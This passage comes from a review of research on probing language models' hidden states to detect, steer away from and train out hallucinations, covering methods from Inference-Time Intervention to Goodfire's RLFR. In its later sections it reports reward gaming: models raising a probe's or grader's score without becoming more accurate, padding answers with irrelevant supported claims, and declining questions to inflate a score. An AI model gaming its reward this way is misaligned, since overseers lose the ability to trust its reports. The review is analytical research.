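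In most tests the teacher was another copy of the student, so it had no extra knowledge. Luo and colleagues also used a separate model that scores reasoning steps to decide when to consult the probe. Together, the scoring model and the probe selected 539 of 3,839 attempts. Of these, 51% were headed for a wrong answer, compared with about 23% of problems in general. But consulting the teacher raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on the selected problems and 0.03 points overall.

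The gains and losses in accuracy almost cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the 28 selected problems that the student had got wrong in all five earlier attempts, but fell by 14 points on the 135 that it had got right every time. When the system consulted the probe at fixed intervals instead, without the step-scoring model, it selected more answers that were already right and lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 points.

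A stronger teacher didn't reliably solve the problem. When Qwen3-14B taught Qwen3-1.7B for up to five rounds at fixed intervals, the student did worse than when it answered its own questions. More selective timing improved results slightly. In this setup, the student still has to use the teacher's reply correctly and finish the solution, whereas with a router the stronger model answers by itself.

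### A second attempt by the same model

A second attempt can help even without a stronger model. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 TriviaQA questions, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always chose its most probable token, so random variation between attempts can't explain the gain.

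The gain depended on the model rejecting few of its right answers. It approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it rejected about 110 right answers and 560 wrong ones. At least about 160 of those wrong answers became right on the second attempt. Revising the rejected answers would therefore have raised accuracy even if all 110 right ones had become wrong.

This gain came from the model's own verdicts, not from a probe. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict which corrections would succeed from the hidden state at the line break right after the first answer. Of 856 wrong answers that the model changed, about a third became right, and the probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.61. A combination of the model's stated confidence and output probabilities scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

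An AUROC of 0.61 is too low to help much in deciding which questions to retry. If the scores for questions where a retry succeeds and questions where it fails follow bell curves of equal width, a retry would succeed on about 40% of the higher-scoring half and 26% of the lower-scoring half. A stronger model that got half of these questions right would fix more errors in both groups.

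## Changing the hidden state before the model answers

A system can steer the base model to make its first answer more likely to be right, instead of generating a second answer or paying for a stronger model. Most steering methods only add a vector to a hidden state, which takes almost no computation. But they add no outside facts, so they can help only where the model already holds the right answer in some form.

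### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, towards truthful answers. They trained a linear probe on each attention head's output at the last token to tell true answers from false ones, using 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Many probes were about as accurate as guessing, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

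They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs at every token the model generated:

new output = output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is a unit vector that points from the head's average output for false answers to its average for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets how many standard deviations each selected head's output moves. Li and colleagues chose α = 15. The shift is the same for every question, and a developer can build it permanently into the model. The probes only help to choose the heads, and no verifier decides which answers need changing.

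Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. The last column of the table uses a different test, in which the model ranks answers written in advance. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B that other researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions.

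| Base model | True | True × informative | Ranks a true answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

Dividing the second column by the first gives the share of informative answers. That share fell from 93% to 84% for Vicuna and from 97% to 89% for LLaMA-7B, so part of the gain in truthfulness came from giving fewer informative answers. Stronger steering produced more replies of "I have no comment". Putting sample questions and answers in LLaMA-7B's prompt gave a combined score of 49.5%, better than steering alone.

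The gains were smaller on ordinary factual questions. With the directions from TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (questions from Google searches), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. In all three tests the model chose between supplied answers. For the first two, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to go with the correct one. The results therefore don't show that the steered model would be correct more often when writing its own answers.

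### FactCheckmate's classifier and correction network

Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FACTCHECKMATE*, added a verifier that decides when to steer. Their classifier, a small neural network, averages the hidden states of the question's tokens at one layer and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. If the probability is 0.3 or lower, a second network steps in before the first word of the answer. This correction network, g, reads the hidden state h of the question's last token and computes a vector to add to it:

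new h = h + g(h)

Because g depends on h, the shift varies from question to question, unlike in Inference-Time Intervention. A variant draws up to 30 random versions of the vector and uses the one that gives the highest classifier score. The whole system adds about 1.2% to the running time.

Alnuhait and colleagues trained the correction network by minimising the squared distance between the corrected hidden state and a target. When the model had answered a question correctly, the target was its own hidden state at the end of that answer, so the network learned to leave that state unchanged. When the model had answered wrongly, they ran it on the same question followed by the correct answer and used the last hidden state from that run as the target.

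The target comes from a text containing the correct answer, which is unavailable for a new question. If h contains no information about the answer, the shift with the smallest squared error is an average over many possible targets. That shift might make the hidden state more like that of a correct answer in general without adding the missing fact. Another problem is that the network trains on hidden states from the end of an answer, but in use it receives one from the end of a question.

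### Detection accuracy and transfer

Alnuhait and colleagues tested the classifier on 15 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. About half of the answers were right, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Questions | Accuracy from the question alone |
|---|---|
| NQ-open (Google searches) | 70% to 79% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 68% to 79% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 66% to 80% |
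| MMLU (science and technology exams) | 80% to 97% |

The MMLU scores may be inflated because the researchers turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. A question such as "Which of the following is a metal?" has no definite answer without its options, and a classifier could learn to recognise such questions from their wording.

The classifier transferred poorly to new data. For Llama 2 7B, a classifier trained on medical questions was 72.9% accurate on them, but one trained on NQ-open and MMLU was only 58.8% accurate. Adding medical questions to that mixture raised accuracy only to 59.3%. A classifier trained on one model and tested on another scored between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. This is unsurprising, since nothing makes separately trained models arrange their hidden states in the same way. A classifier trained on three models together scored between 69% and 76% on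 those three.

To check whether the classifier was merely recognising hard questions, Alnuhait and colleagues trained it on Llama 2 7B's word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Accuracy on medical questions fell to 52.3%, and they concluded that question difficulty did not explain their results. That conclusion is too strong, because an average of word embeddings shows roughly which words a question contains, but difficulty also depends on how the words combine. The control rules out simple word counts as the explanation, and only for one dataset and one model. A classifier trained on the full text of the questions would have been a stronger test.

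### Win rates and correct answers

The paper's headline result is that answers were "34.4% more factual" with the intervention. GPT-4o compared the original and steered answers to each question and judged which, if either, was correct. The 34.4% is the average increase in win rate over the unmodified models, not a count of correct answers.

Alnuhait and colleagues labeled the classifier's training data using exact match, which requires an answer to match the reference. They rejected it for judging the intervention because it gives no credit for partial improvement. In their example, the correct answer is "May 2024", the original model answers "2025" and the steered model answers "May". Exact match marks both wrong, although "May" is closer. A judge that prefers "May" is detecting a real improvement, but a user who needs the full date still doesn't have it.

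The judge, GPT-4o, could also reward a model for not answering, because its instructions were to favour a response that shows uncertainty over a wrong one. When asked who played Angela's father in the television series *Boy Meets World*, the original model named the wrong actor and the steered one wrote "(Unknown)". GPT-4o preferred "(Unknown)", though both answers would score zero on an accuracy test.

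The win rate doesn't show how many answers steering corrected. Suppose that 100 original answers are all wrong, and that steering brings 60 of them closer to the truth or changes them to "unknown", makes 26 worse and leaves 14 unchanged. The steered model then wins 60 comparisons to 26, a lead of 34 points, without giving any more correct answers. The paper does give examples of answers that the real intervention corrected, such as changing "Season six" to "Season five" for a character's return.

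Alnuhait and colleagues also checked whether the intervention made correct answers worse, using Llama 3.1 8B's responses to 1,362 medical questions. The model had answered only 185 correctly, so there were few correct answers to damage. The classifier flagged 681 responses, only nine of them correct, and the intervention made two of those nine worse. The paper describes the other 672 flagged answers as improved, but 672 is just the number of wrong answers the classifier detected. The paper does not report how many of these became correct, though three would have been enough to outweigh the damage.

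This result is also hard to reconcile with the win rates. If nearly all the flagged answers were already wrong, the original answer should rarely have been the only correct one. Yet the unmodified models' win rates on NQ-open were all at least 34%. The two results come from different datasets, but GPT-4o was probably often choosing between two wrong answers.

### Forty-five answers repaired, thirty-seven broken

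Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, counted both the answers that changed from wrong to right and those that changed from right to wrong. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA. It reasoned in writing and then chose a letter, so each answer was clearly right or wrong.

In one experiment, a probe estimated at every generated token how likely the final answer was to be correct, and the system steered the model only when the estimate was low. Without steering, the model answered 180 of 300 questions correctly.

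| Method | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 60.0% |
| Steer at every token | 39 | 63 | 52.0% |
| Steer when the probe's estimate is below 0.5 | 37 | 46 | 57.0% |
| Steer when it is below 0.3 | 35 | 31 | 61.3% |
| Steer along the probe's own direction when it is below 0.5 | 38 | 37 | 60.3% |
| Scale the steering by the probe's estimate | 45 | 37 | 62.7% |

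Steering at every token corrected 39 wrong answers but made 63 right answers wrong. Steering only when the probe's estimate was below 0.3 halved the number of new errors and kept 35 of the 39 corrections. But the best result was a net gain of only eight answers, which is not statistically significant. The model's accuracy varied by more than three points between unsteered runs on the full test of 1,273 questions, so some of the corrections and new errors are probably random.

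The probe was also poor at choosing when to steer. Liu had trained it on the last token of finished answers, and its estimate was below 0.5 for 93% of the tokens in the middle of an answer. Even with the stricter threshold, 61% of tokens were steered. A probe trained on unfinished answers might choose better moments to steer, so this experiment does not show what a good trigger could achieve.

Better timing might not help if the added vector doesn't correct answers. Liu tested 29 set-ups with fixed directions, mostly on the full test, and none reliably improved accuracy. In a typical set-up, steering corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers but made 17.4% of the right ones wrong. About two thirds of the answers were right to begin with, so by the break-even formula, steering corrected about 11 answers per 100 questions and made about as many wrong. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

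The directions seem to overlap with ones the model needs for its reasoning. Liu focused on questions that the model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Removing the direction associated with these errors corrected 131 wrong answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect on average. The steering code worked, since it also raised refusals on 50 borderline requests from four to as many as nine.

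### A learned correction

A small neural network did better than any fixed vector. Liu trained it to move the hidden states of wrong answers towards the average state of correct ones, while changing the states of correct answers as little as possible. Like FactCheckmate's correction network, it computes a different shift for each hidden state, so Liu's result is the closest available test of whether that approach improves plain accuracy. Liu did not use a probe to decide when to apply the network.

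The network corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. The gain is statistically significant, but it comes from one training run on one model.

Liu's probe for finished answers, which had an AUROC of 0.61 on the test questions, could add a little to the network's net gain. Applying the network only to the answers that the probe flagged would raise that gain from 36 answers to at most about 42. This estimate assumes that the probe's scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and that the network's chances of repairing a wrong answer and of breaking a right one don't depend on the score.

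Other methods worked better on the same questions. Sampling ten answers and returning the one with the highest probe score raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and a majority vote among the ten raised it by 7.4. Both take about ten times as much computation as a single answer. When the system answered only the 60% of questions with the highest probe scores, accuracy on those questions rose by 5.5 points.

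### A direction for reading and a direction for steering

Engineers often steer a model along the direction of their most accurate probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using six steering strengths for each. None of the 42 combinations corrected any hallucinated answers. The method changed only one token's hidden state at one layer, so a broader change might have worked better.

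The earlier two-number example shows why a good probe can make a poor steering vector. Correct answers averaged (5, 3) and incorrect ones (2, 3), and the best probe subtracted the second number from the first. Steering along the probe's direction would raise the first number and lower the second, but moving from the incorrect average to the correct one requires raising only the first.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) also found that directions that were better for detecting truthfulness could be worse for steering towards it. They tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using a range of directions between a probe corrected for variation within each group and the plain difference between the group averages (the mean difference). They scaled the change to the hidden state so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions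 on unrelated text equally. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But steering towards truthful answers along a direction near the best probe was only 21% to 64% as strong as steering along the mean difference.

Li and colleagues had already found this in LLaMA-7B. Their combined score was 42.3% when they steered along the mean difference and 34.8% when they steered along the probes' own weights, compared with 31.2% for random directions and 30.5% without steering. A system that uses a probe to decide when to steer should therefore take its steering direction from something other than the probe's weights.

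### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also tested a complete system designed to make the model abstain rather than to correct its answers. A probe read the last token of each of 4,000 PopQA questions and flagged those the model seemed unable to answer. For flagged questions, the system pushed the hidden state towards "unknown". The prompt already allowed the model to say "I don't know", and it did so on more than half of the questions without steering.

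To see which errors changed, the researchers sampled five more answers to each question. They called an error uncertain if no answer was right and the original answer came up at most twice in the five samples, and confident if the original answer came up at least four times. The first number in each table cell is for steering the model on every question, and the second is for steering it only on flagged questions.

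| Base model | Right answers lost | Uncertain errors turned into abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 63 → 21 (of 845) | 80 → 52 (of 180) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 → 4 (of 472) | 37 → 31 (of 123) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5 → 4 (of 644) | 60 → 57 (of 328) |

In LLaMA and Qwen, the probe prevented at least about two thirds of the damage. A much simpler trigger, based on how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first tokens, did about as well overall. It kept more of the benefit in LLaMA, where it lost 29 right answers and withdrew 72 uncertain errors, but did slightly worse in Qwen.

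Steering produced almost no new correct answers. The three models together made 139 errors on questions where at least one other sampled answer was correct. Applying steering to every question corrected about ten of these errors, and a random vector with the same side effects corrected about nine. Only 2% to 5% of confident errors became abstentions. This form of steering is therefore another way to withhold answers, and it lowers overall accuracy.

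### Errors that steering can repair

Steering is more likely to work when the model has the right information but fails to use it. *HACK* (2025) separated hallucinations of this kind from those where the model lacked the information, and found that steering reduced only the first kind. It also found that changing the main hidden state lowered accuracy on questions the model had been answering correctly, while changing attention heads did the least harm. This supports changing attention heads, as Inference-Time Intervention does.

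The highest repair rate comes from an AI agent that operates web pages. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examined cases where the agent tried to use a page element that did not exist. Steering at the token where the agent began to name the element fixed 85.4% of these errors and broke only 7% of the valid choices. Steering may have worked so well because the agent didn't have to recall a fact. A fix means only that the agent chose an element that existed, which may not have been the right one for the task. The effect also differed consistently between prompt formats, which suggests that the steering vector had partly captured the format rather than the error.

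A medical test had more mixed results. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used a probe that separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, although the model had recognised only 65 of 144 hazards. Strong steering corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss four of the 65 it had caught, raising the share of hazards recognised from 45% to 56%. These counts cover only the hazardous cases. Steering the model towards answering "hazard" could also cause false alarms on harmless ones, much as lowering the threshold would.

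The clearest evidence that a probe can make an intervention more accurate comes from a method that does not change the hidden states. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, used the CLAP verifier to decide when a model should answer again with DoLa. DoLa changes the token probabilities by comparing the last layer's predictions with those of earlier layers. The table gives the share of correct answers on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, a set of yes-no questions that require several steps of reasoning.

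| Base model and dataset | Original answer | Always use DoLa | Use DoLa when CLAP flags the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, TriviaQA | 57.3% | 48.6% | 56.3% |
| Llama-7B, StrategyQA | 60.0% | 64.0% | 65.9% |
| Alpaca-7B, TriviaQA | 34.2% | 33.8% | 41.9% |
| Alpaca-7B, StrategyQA | 43.4% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, TriviaQA | 14.6% | 28.3% | 31.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, StrategyQA | 42.8% | 59.4% | 62.7% |
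| Average | 42.1% | 49.1% | 53.8% |

Using the verifier to decide when to apply DoLa worked better than always applying it in all six cases, because the verifier blocked many of the changes that made correct answers wrong. For Alpaca, it kept 80% of DoLa's corrections and let through only 22% of its new errors. For Llama-7B, it kept 58% of the corrections and let through 33% of the new errors, which was not enough on TriviaQA, where the original answers were still slightly better.

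Some of the larger gains over the original answers may reflect formatting. Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, scored 14.6% on TriviaQA, while Llama-7B scored 57.3%. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have removed so much knowledge. Suresh and colleagues graded these answers by how many words they shared with the reference, which penalises long replies. On StrategyQA, Alpaca and Vicuna started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their improvement could come from DoLa producing answers in the expected form.

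The quality of the second answer also mattered. When Suresh and colleagues replaced DoLa with a random sample from the same model, the average was 42.7%, almost the same as the 42.1% for the original answers. The verifier still left most of the right answers unchanged, but the random samples were rarely better than the wrong answers they replaced.

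## Training a model to correct itself with probe scores as the reward

Most of the steering methods tested so far spoiled nearly as many answers as they corrected, or turned wrong answers into refusals. A developer can instead use a verifier's scores during training to teach the model to give better answers. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned models on a probe's confidence, but this improved only the models' stated confidence. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, trained a model to correct or withdraw its own false claims. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters.

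Prasad and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well in mathematics, where a program can check an answer at almost no cost. Checking the claims in a biography takes web searches, which are too expensive to repeat millions of times. They therefore trained probes to predict what a search would find and used the probes' scores as the reward.

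The researchers counted 58% fewer hallucinations in the full system's long answers than in the original model's. Only a small part of that reduction came from correcting false claims.

### From an invented book to a correction

To train the probes, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma answer about 21,000 of the fact-heavy LongFact++ prompts, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out about five million claims and checked each one twice with web search. It marked 65% of them as supported and 23% as not supported, and could not settle the other 12%. The researchers counted only the claims marked "not supported" as hallucinations.

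In one test answer, Gemma cited "Valiant, L. (1984). *Machine learning*. Springer." Leslie Valiant is a real computer scientist, but he wrote no such book. To identify the reference as a single claim, a localisation probe reads the hidden states at layer 20 of Gemma's 48 layers and predicts whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. A classification probe then reads the hidden states of the whole claim at layers 20 and 30 and estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the system stops the answer there.

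In a separate prompt, the system then tells the model that a student wrote the answer and that a grader has questioned the reference. The prompt asks the model to maintain the claim if it is certain the claim is true, retract it if it doesn't know, and correct it only if it knows the specific truth. The model then writes a short continuation that carries out its choice, without access to a search engine.

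The trained model chose to correct its reference to Valiant's book, writing that there was no such book and that Valiant had published his main contributions in research papers. The system added this text after the false reference, which stayed in the answer, and the model continued from there. In the best-performing version, the model writes 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim. The system keeps those that take the most common action and inserts the one that another probe scores highest.

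When the model retracts a claim, it does not offer a replacement. For example, after citing an invented 2018 paper on wearable electronics, it wrote that it was not familiar with the paper and advised the reader to check the citation.

### Scoring corrections and retractions

Two more probes score the responses, one for corrections and one for retractions. A good retraction only has to identify the false detail, while a good correction also has to replace it with something true. Prasad and colleagues trained these probes on Gemini's grades of about 659,000 responses that the untrained model gave to false claims. The untrained model maintained 39% of the false claims, and only 15% of its attempted corrections succeeded. Its retractions succeeded 69% of the time, but it retracted just 13% of the claims.

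Retracting is therefore the easier way to earn a reward, and a model could learn to retract everything. To prevent this, the reward favours corrections. If s is the probe's estimate that a response succeeds, the rewards are

correction: s

retraction: 0.65 × (s − λ)

The program keeps s and s − λ between 0.1 and 0.95, and it caps the reward for a less specific correction at 0.65. The number λ starts at 0, rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the valid responses, and falls when they make up less. With λ at 0.1, a retraction that is 90% likely to succeed earns 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, so a correction that is 60% likely to succeed earns more. A copy of the original Gemma also checks each response. An unreadable response earns −0.2, and one that is too vague or doesn't match the chosen action earns nothing.

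The model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Prasad and colleagues ran 360 training steps of 32,768 responses each, nearly 12 million in all. After 60 steps, the model successfully retracted 50% and corrected fewer than 3% of the false claims that the probes caught. By the end of training, it retracted 36% and corrected 16.5%.

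When the probes flagged a true claim by mistake, the untrained model kept the claim 29% to 44% of the time, depending on the run, but the trained model almost never did. The paper describes rewards for correcting and retracting claims but none for maintaining them, which would explain this side effect of the training.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new prompts about people, medicine, law and research literature. The table shows the number of false claims per answer, averaged over three runs.

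| Stage | False claims per answer | Change, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | −10% |
| Trained model, responses inserted as it writes | 9.6 | −35% |
| Subtracting claims it corrected | 8.4 | −7% |
| Subtracting claims it retracted | 6.5 | −11% |
| Adding true claims it wrongly changed | 7.4 | +5% |

The first 10 points come from the trained model itself, which makes fewer false claims even when no probe monitors it. The last three rows add up to the 13 points that Prasad and colleagues attribute to resolving flagged claims.

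The largest part, 35 points, comes from placing the responses in the running text. A model that has just corrected a false date is less likely to build further claims on it. Reading its own corrections may also make the model more careful in general. The paper does not establish how much each effect contributes, and it reports no test with similar text inserted at random places.

The probes caught 56% of the trained system's false claims. The model corrected 22% of those it caught, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. So 0.56 × 0.22, or about 12%, of all its false claims became correct statements. Another 20% were retracted, and the remaining 68% were neither corrected nor retracted.

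This 12% is close to the 13 points only by coincidence. The 12% counts only corrections, as a share of the 9.6 false claims per answer that the trained system writes. The 13 points count corrections and retractions, minus the damage to true claims, as a share of the untrained model's 17.5 false claims. Corrections alone are only 7% of those 17.5 claims.

Even a successful correction may tell the reader little. The paper's appendix shows 20 randomly chosen responses, and Gemini graded seven of them as successful corrections. In five of the seven, the model replaced an invented detail with a general statement. The correction about Valiant is one of the five, and it doesn't mention the famous paper on machine learning that he did publish in 1984, "A Theory of the Learnable". Another answer gave a specific road accident as an example of blood loss, and the correction said that blood loss usually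 has causes such as internal bleeding.

Resolving flagged claims added very few correct statements. Per answer, the model turned 1.2 false claims into true ones and wrongly changed or withdrew 0.9 true ones, a net gain of about 0.3. The trained model changes nearly every claim the probes flag, so the gain depends on how many of those claims are actually false. With a 22% correction rate, the number of correct statements rises only if at least 82% of the flagged claims are false, and about 85% were. If retracting a false claim also counts as a success, 63% is enough.

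Inserting the responses may have added more correct statements than this. Answers from the untrained model each contained about 46 claims that Gemini did not mark as false, and answers from the full system contained about 50. However, Gemini could not determine whether some of these claims were true, and others may come from the inserted corrections.

### The untrained model with the same probes

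Much of the reduction does not depend on reinforcement learning. When the original Gemma used the same monitoring probes and inserted its own responses into the answer, hallucinations fell by 31%. Goodfire attributes 24.9 of those points to the effect of the inserted text on the rest of the answer. The trained model also achieved a 31% reduction without inserting anything, if its corrections are counted as though a reader saw them beside the text.

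Training improved the quality of the responses most. The next table gives the share of caught hallucinations that each version corrected or retracted when the responses were kept out of the answer.

| Version | Corrected | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, one response | 4% | 13% |
| Untrained model, best of 256 by its own ratings | 6% | 16% |
| Untrained model, best of 256 by the probes | 14% | 20% |
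| Trained model, one response | 17% | 36% |
| Trained model, best of 32 by the probes | 23% | 32% |

Choosing among Gemma's responses by its own written ratings barely helped, while choosing with probes on its hidden states more than tripled the share of corrections. The trained model did better with a single response than the untrained model did with 256. In the full system, choosing among 32 responses added only one to two points to the overall reduction, because most of that reduction came from other sources.

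Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples. They used about 176,000 examples, matching the number of corrections and retractions that Gemini had graded as successful. With inserted responses, the fine-tuned model reduced hallucinations by 39%, compared with 58% for RLFR. Without them, the reductions were 10% and 31%. The fine-tuned model made no fewer false claims when left to write by itself. This comparison used a single run, but it suggests that the model learned more from practising with scored attempts than from copying successful ones.

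An earlier version of the project used Gemma's own written judgements as the reward, and the model hallucinated more. That experiment was not repeated with the final design.

### Checks for side effects

A model can make fewer errors by making fewer claims. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer when nothing was inserted, almost the same as the original's 63.6, and 59.1 with inserted responses. That small drop can't explain the result, since the share of claims that were false fell from 28% to 16%. However, the count doesn't show whether the claims became vaguer. Replacing false claims with ones that nobody can check would also lower the hallucination rate by this measure.

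Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, the largest change among ten standard benchmarks. The other nine scores changed by a point or less. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is probably not due to chance, although Prasad and colleagues describe performance as preserved. Some of the other scores are poor measures of the model's abilities. On MATH, for example, the team's software marked only 23% of the original Gemma's answers as correct, while Google reports 84%, so the software may have missed many right answers.

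Gemini also compared 999 pairs of answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. It chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, essentially a tie. These answers contained no inserted corrections, so the test doesn't show whether readers would accept the text interrupted by corrections that produces the 58% reduction.

The interruptions sometimes ruin an answer. One prompt asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. The model corrected a false detail about the case, then retracted its claim that the case existed. After that, it repeatedly described the case and immediately said it had never heard of it. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of breakdown in about 3% of answers. They expect a stronger model, trained with corrections in its text, to avoid the problem, but they have not tested this.

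### Cost and the choice of grader

The probes' main practical advantage is their low cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the responses in the first 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees. Running the reward probes and the other checks cost about $3,818, roughly one-ninetieth as much. Goodfire estimates that this amount would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini.

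This comparison leaves out the cost of grading the 659,000 responses used to train the two reward probes, which would have been about $23,000 at the same search price. With that cost included, the probes were about 13 times cheaper for this one run. The advantage would grow with longer training, because the labels have to be bought only once.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the claims and responses used to train the probes, and it also measured the final hallucination rate, using the same instructions. If Gemini consistently accepts a certain kind of false correction, the probes will learn to reward it, the model being trained will learn to write it, and the test will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, repeating the web searches, but they do not report how often they agreed with Gemini, so the size of this problem is unknown. Having people or a different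 model grade the final answers would be a better test.

### Keeping the reward tied to accuracy

A model trained on a probe's score may learn to raise that score without becoming more accurate, as Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found with a small arithmetic model in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. Prasad and colleagues guard against this mainly by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it reads the trained model's text. Changes to the trained model's hidden states can therefore affect its score only through the text it writes. A penalty for moving too far from the original model's token probabilities, along with the checks for readability and specificity, keeps that text natural.

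The evidence so far suggests that the safeguard works. As training continued, the probes' scores improved, and Gemini also graded more of the responses as successful. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's own hidden states as on the frozen copy's. When the probes chose the best of 32 responses, the model corrected 22.9% of the caught hallucinations if they read its own hidden states and 22.7% if they read the frozen copy's. Goodfire concludes that training changed the model's behaviour more easily than its internal representations.

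This evidence comes from one model and 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change the result. It also relies on Gemini, whose labels trained the probes, so the model could have learned to exploit mistakes that Gemini and the probes share.

### Rewarding a system that answers from documents

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, applied a similar idea to answering questions from supplied documents. Their system has three parts, all built on the same frozen language model with separate adapters. One part rewrites the question, another selects the relevant documents, and the last writes the answer. All three receive the same reward:

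reward = F1 − 0.08 × H

F1 measures how closely the words of the answer match the reference. H is the estimated risk of hallucination, from 0 to 1. A small neural network computes H from the sizes of selected attention heads' output vectors, averaged over the answer. Jia and colleagues trained this network on true and false answers from TruthfulQA and then kept it fixed. Its AUROC on new TruthfulQA pairs was 0.76.

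The researchers compared the system with MMOA-RAG, an earlier three-part system whose reward depends only on matching the reference answer. An answer counts as unsupported if it contains any claim that the documents don't back up.

| Base model | Unsupported answers, MMOA-RAG | Unsupported answers, with the attention reward | Answers matching the reference exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 21.2% | 40.4% → 41.4% |
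| Llama3-8B | 30.3% | 24.7% | 41.1% → 42.6% |
| Llama2-13B | 31.0% | 27.7% | 38.7% → 41.2% |

The system reduced unsupported answers and gave slightly more right ones, so it did more than turn errors into refusals. It is less clear how much of this came from the attention signal. When Jia and colleagues removed the signal from their system on Qwen3-8B, exact matches fell to 38.7%, below MMOA-RAG's 40.4%, so the two systems must also differ in some other way. The paper doesn't report the rate of unsupported answers without the signal, so it doesn't show how the signal affects hallucination.

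Another control raises doubts about the gain in accuracy. Jia and colleagues shuffled the risk scores among the answers in each batch, so the penalties no longer matched the answers. On RAGTruth, one of the three question sets, the exact-match rate was 36.0% without risk scores, 37.5% with shuffled scores and 38.2% with real ones. Shuffled scores thus produced about two thirds of the gain. On another measure, how much of the relevant evidence the answer contained, shuffled scores did much worse than no scores, and real scores did best. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so chance could explain some of these differences.

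The signal can also penalise an honest answer. One question was why the wife of a Russian grand duke had died, and the selected documents did not give a cause. The system answered "not mentioned", which was true of those documents, but the network gave the answer a high risk score. A developer who wants a system to report missing evidence would need to include such answers in the network's training data.

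### Attempts to reproduce factuality training

No independent replication of RLFR seems to have appeared. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five other methods that train models to be more factual, none of which uses probe scores as the reward. They could not fully reproduce any of the five. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method and compared the results on the same tests, none significantly outperformed the model without this training overall.

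Some of these failures are due as much to the reproduction as to the methods. Amatya and colleagues had the resources for only a tenth of the original training for one method, FactGRPO. But they also found that several rewards encouraged something other than accuracy. FactGRPO's reward counted any supported claim as a success, even one irrelevant to the question, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained such claims. A model trained with another method, KnowRL, declined most of the questions in SimpleQA. Its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but only because the score excluded the questions it declined.

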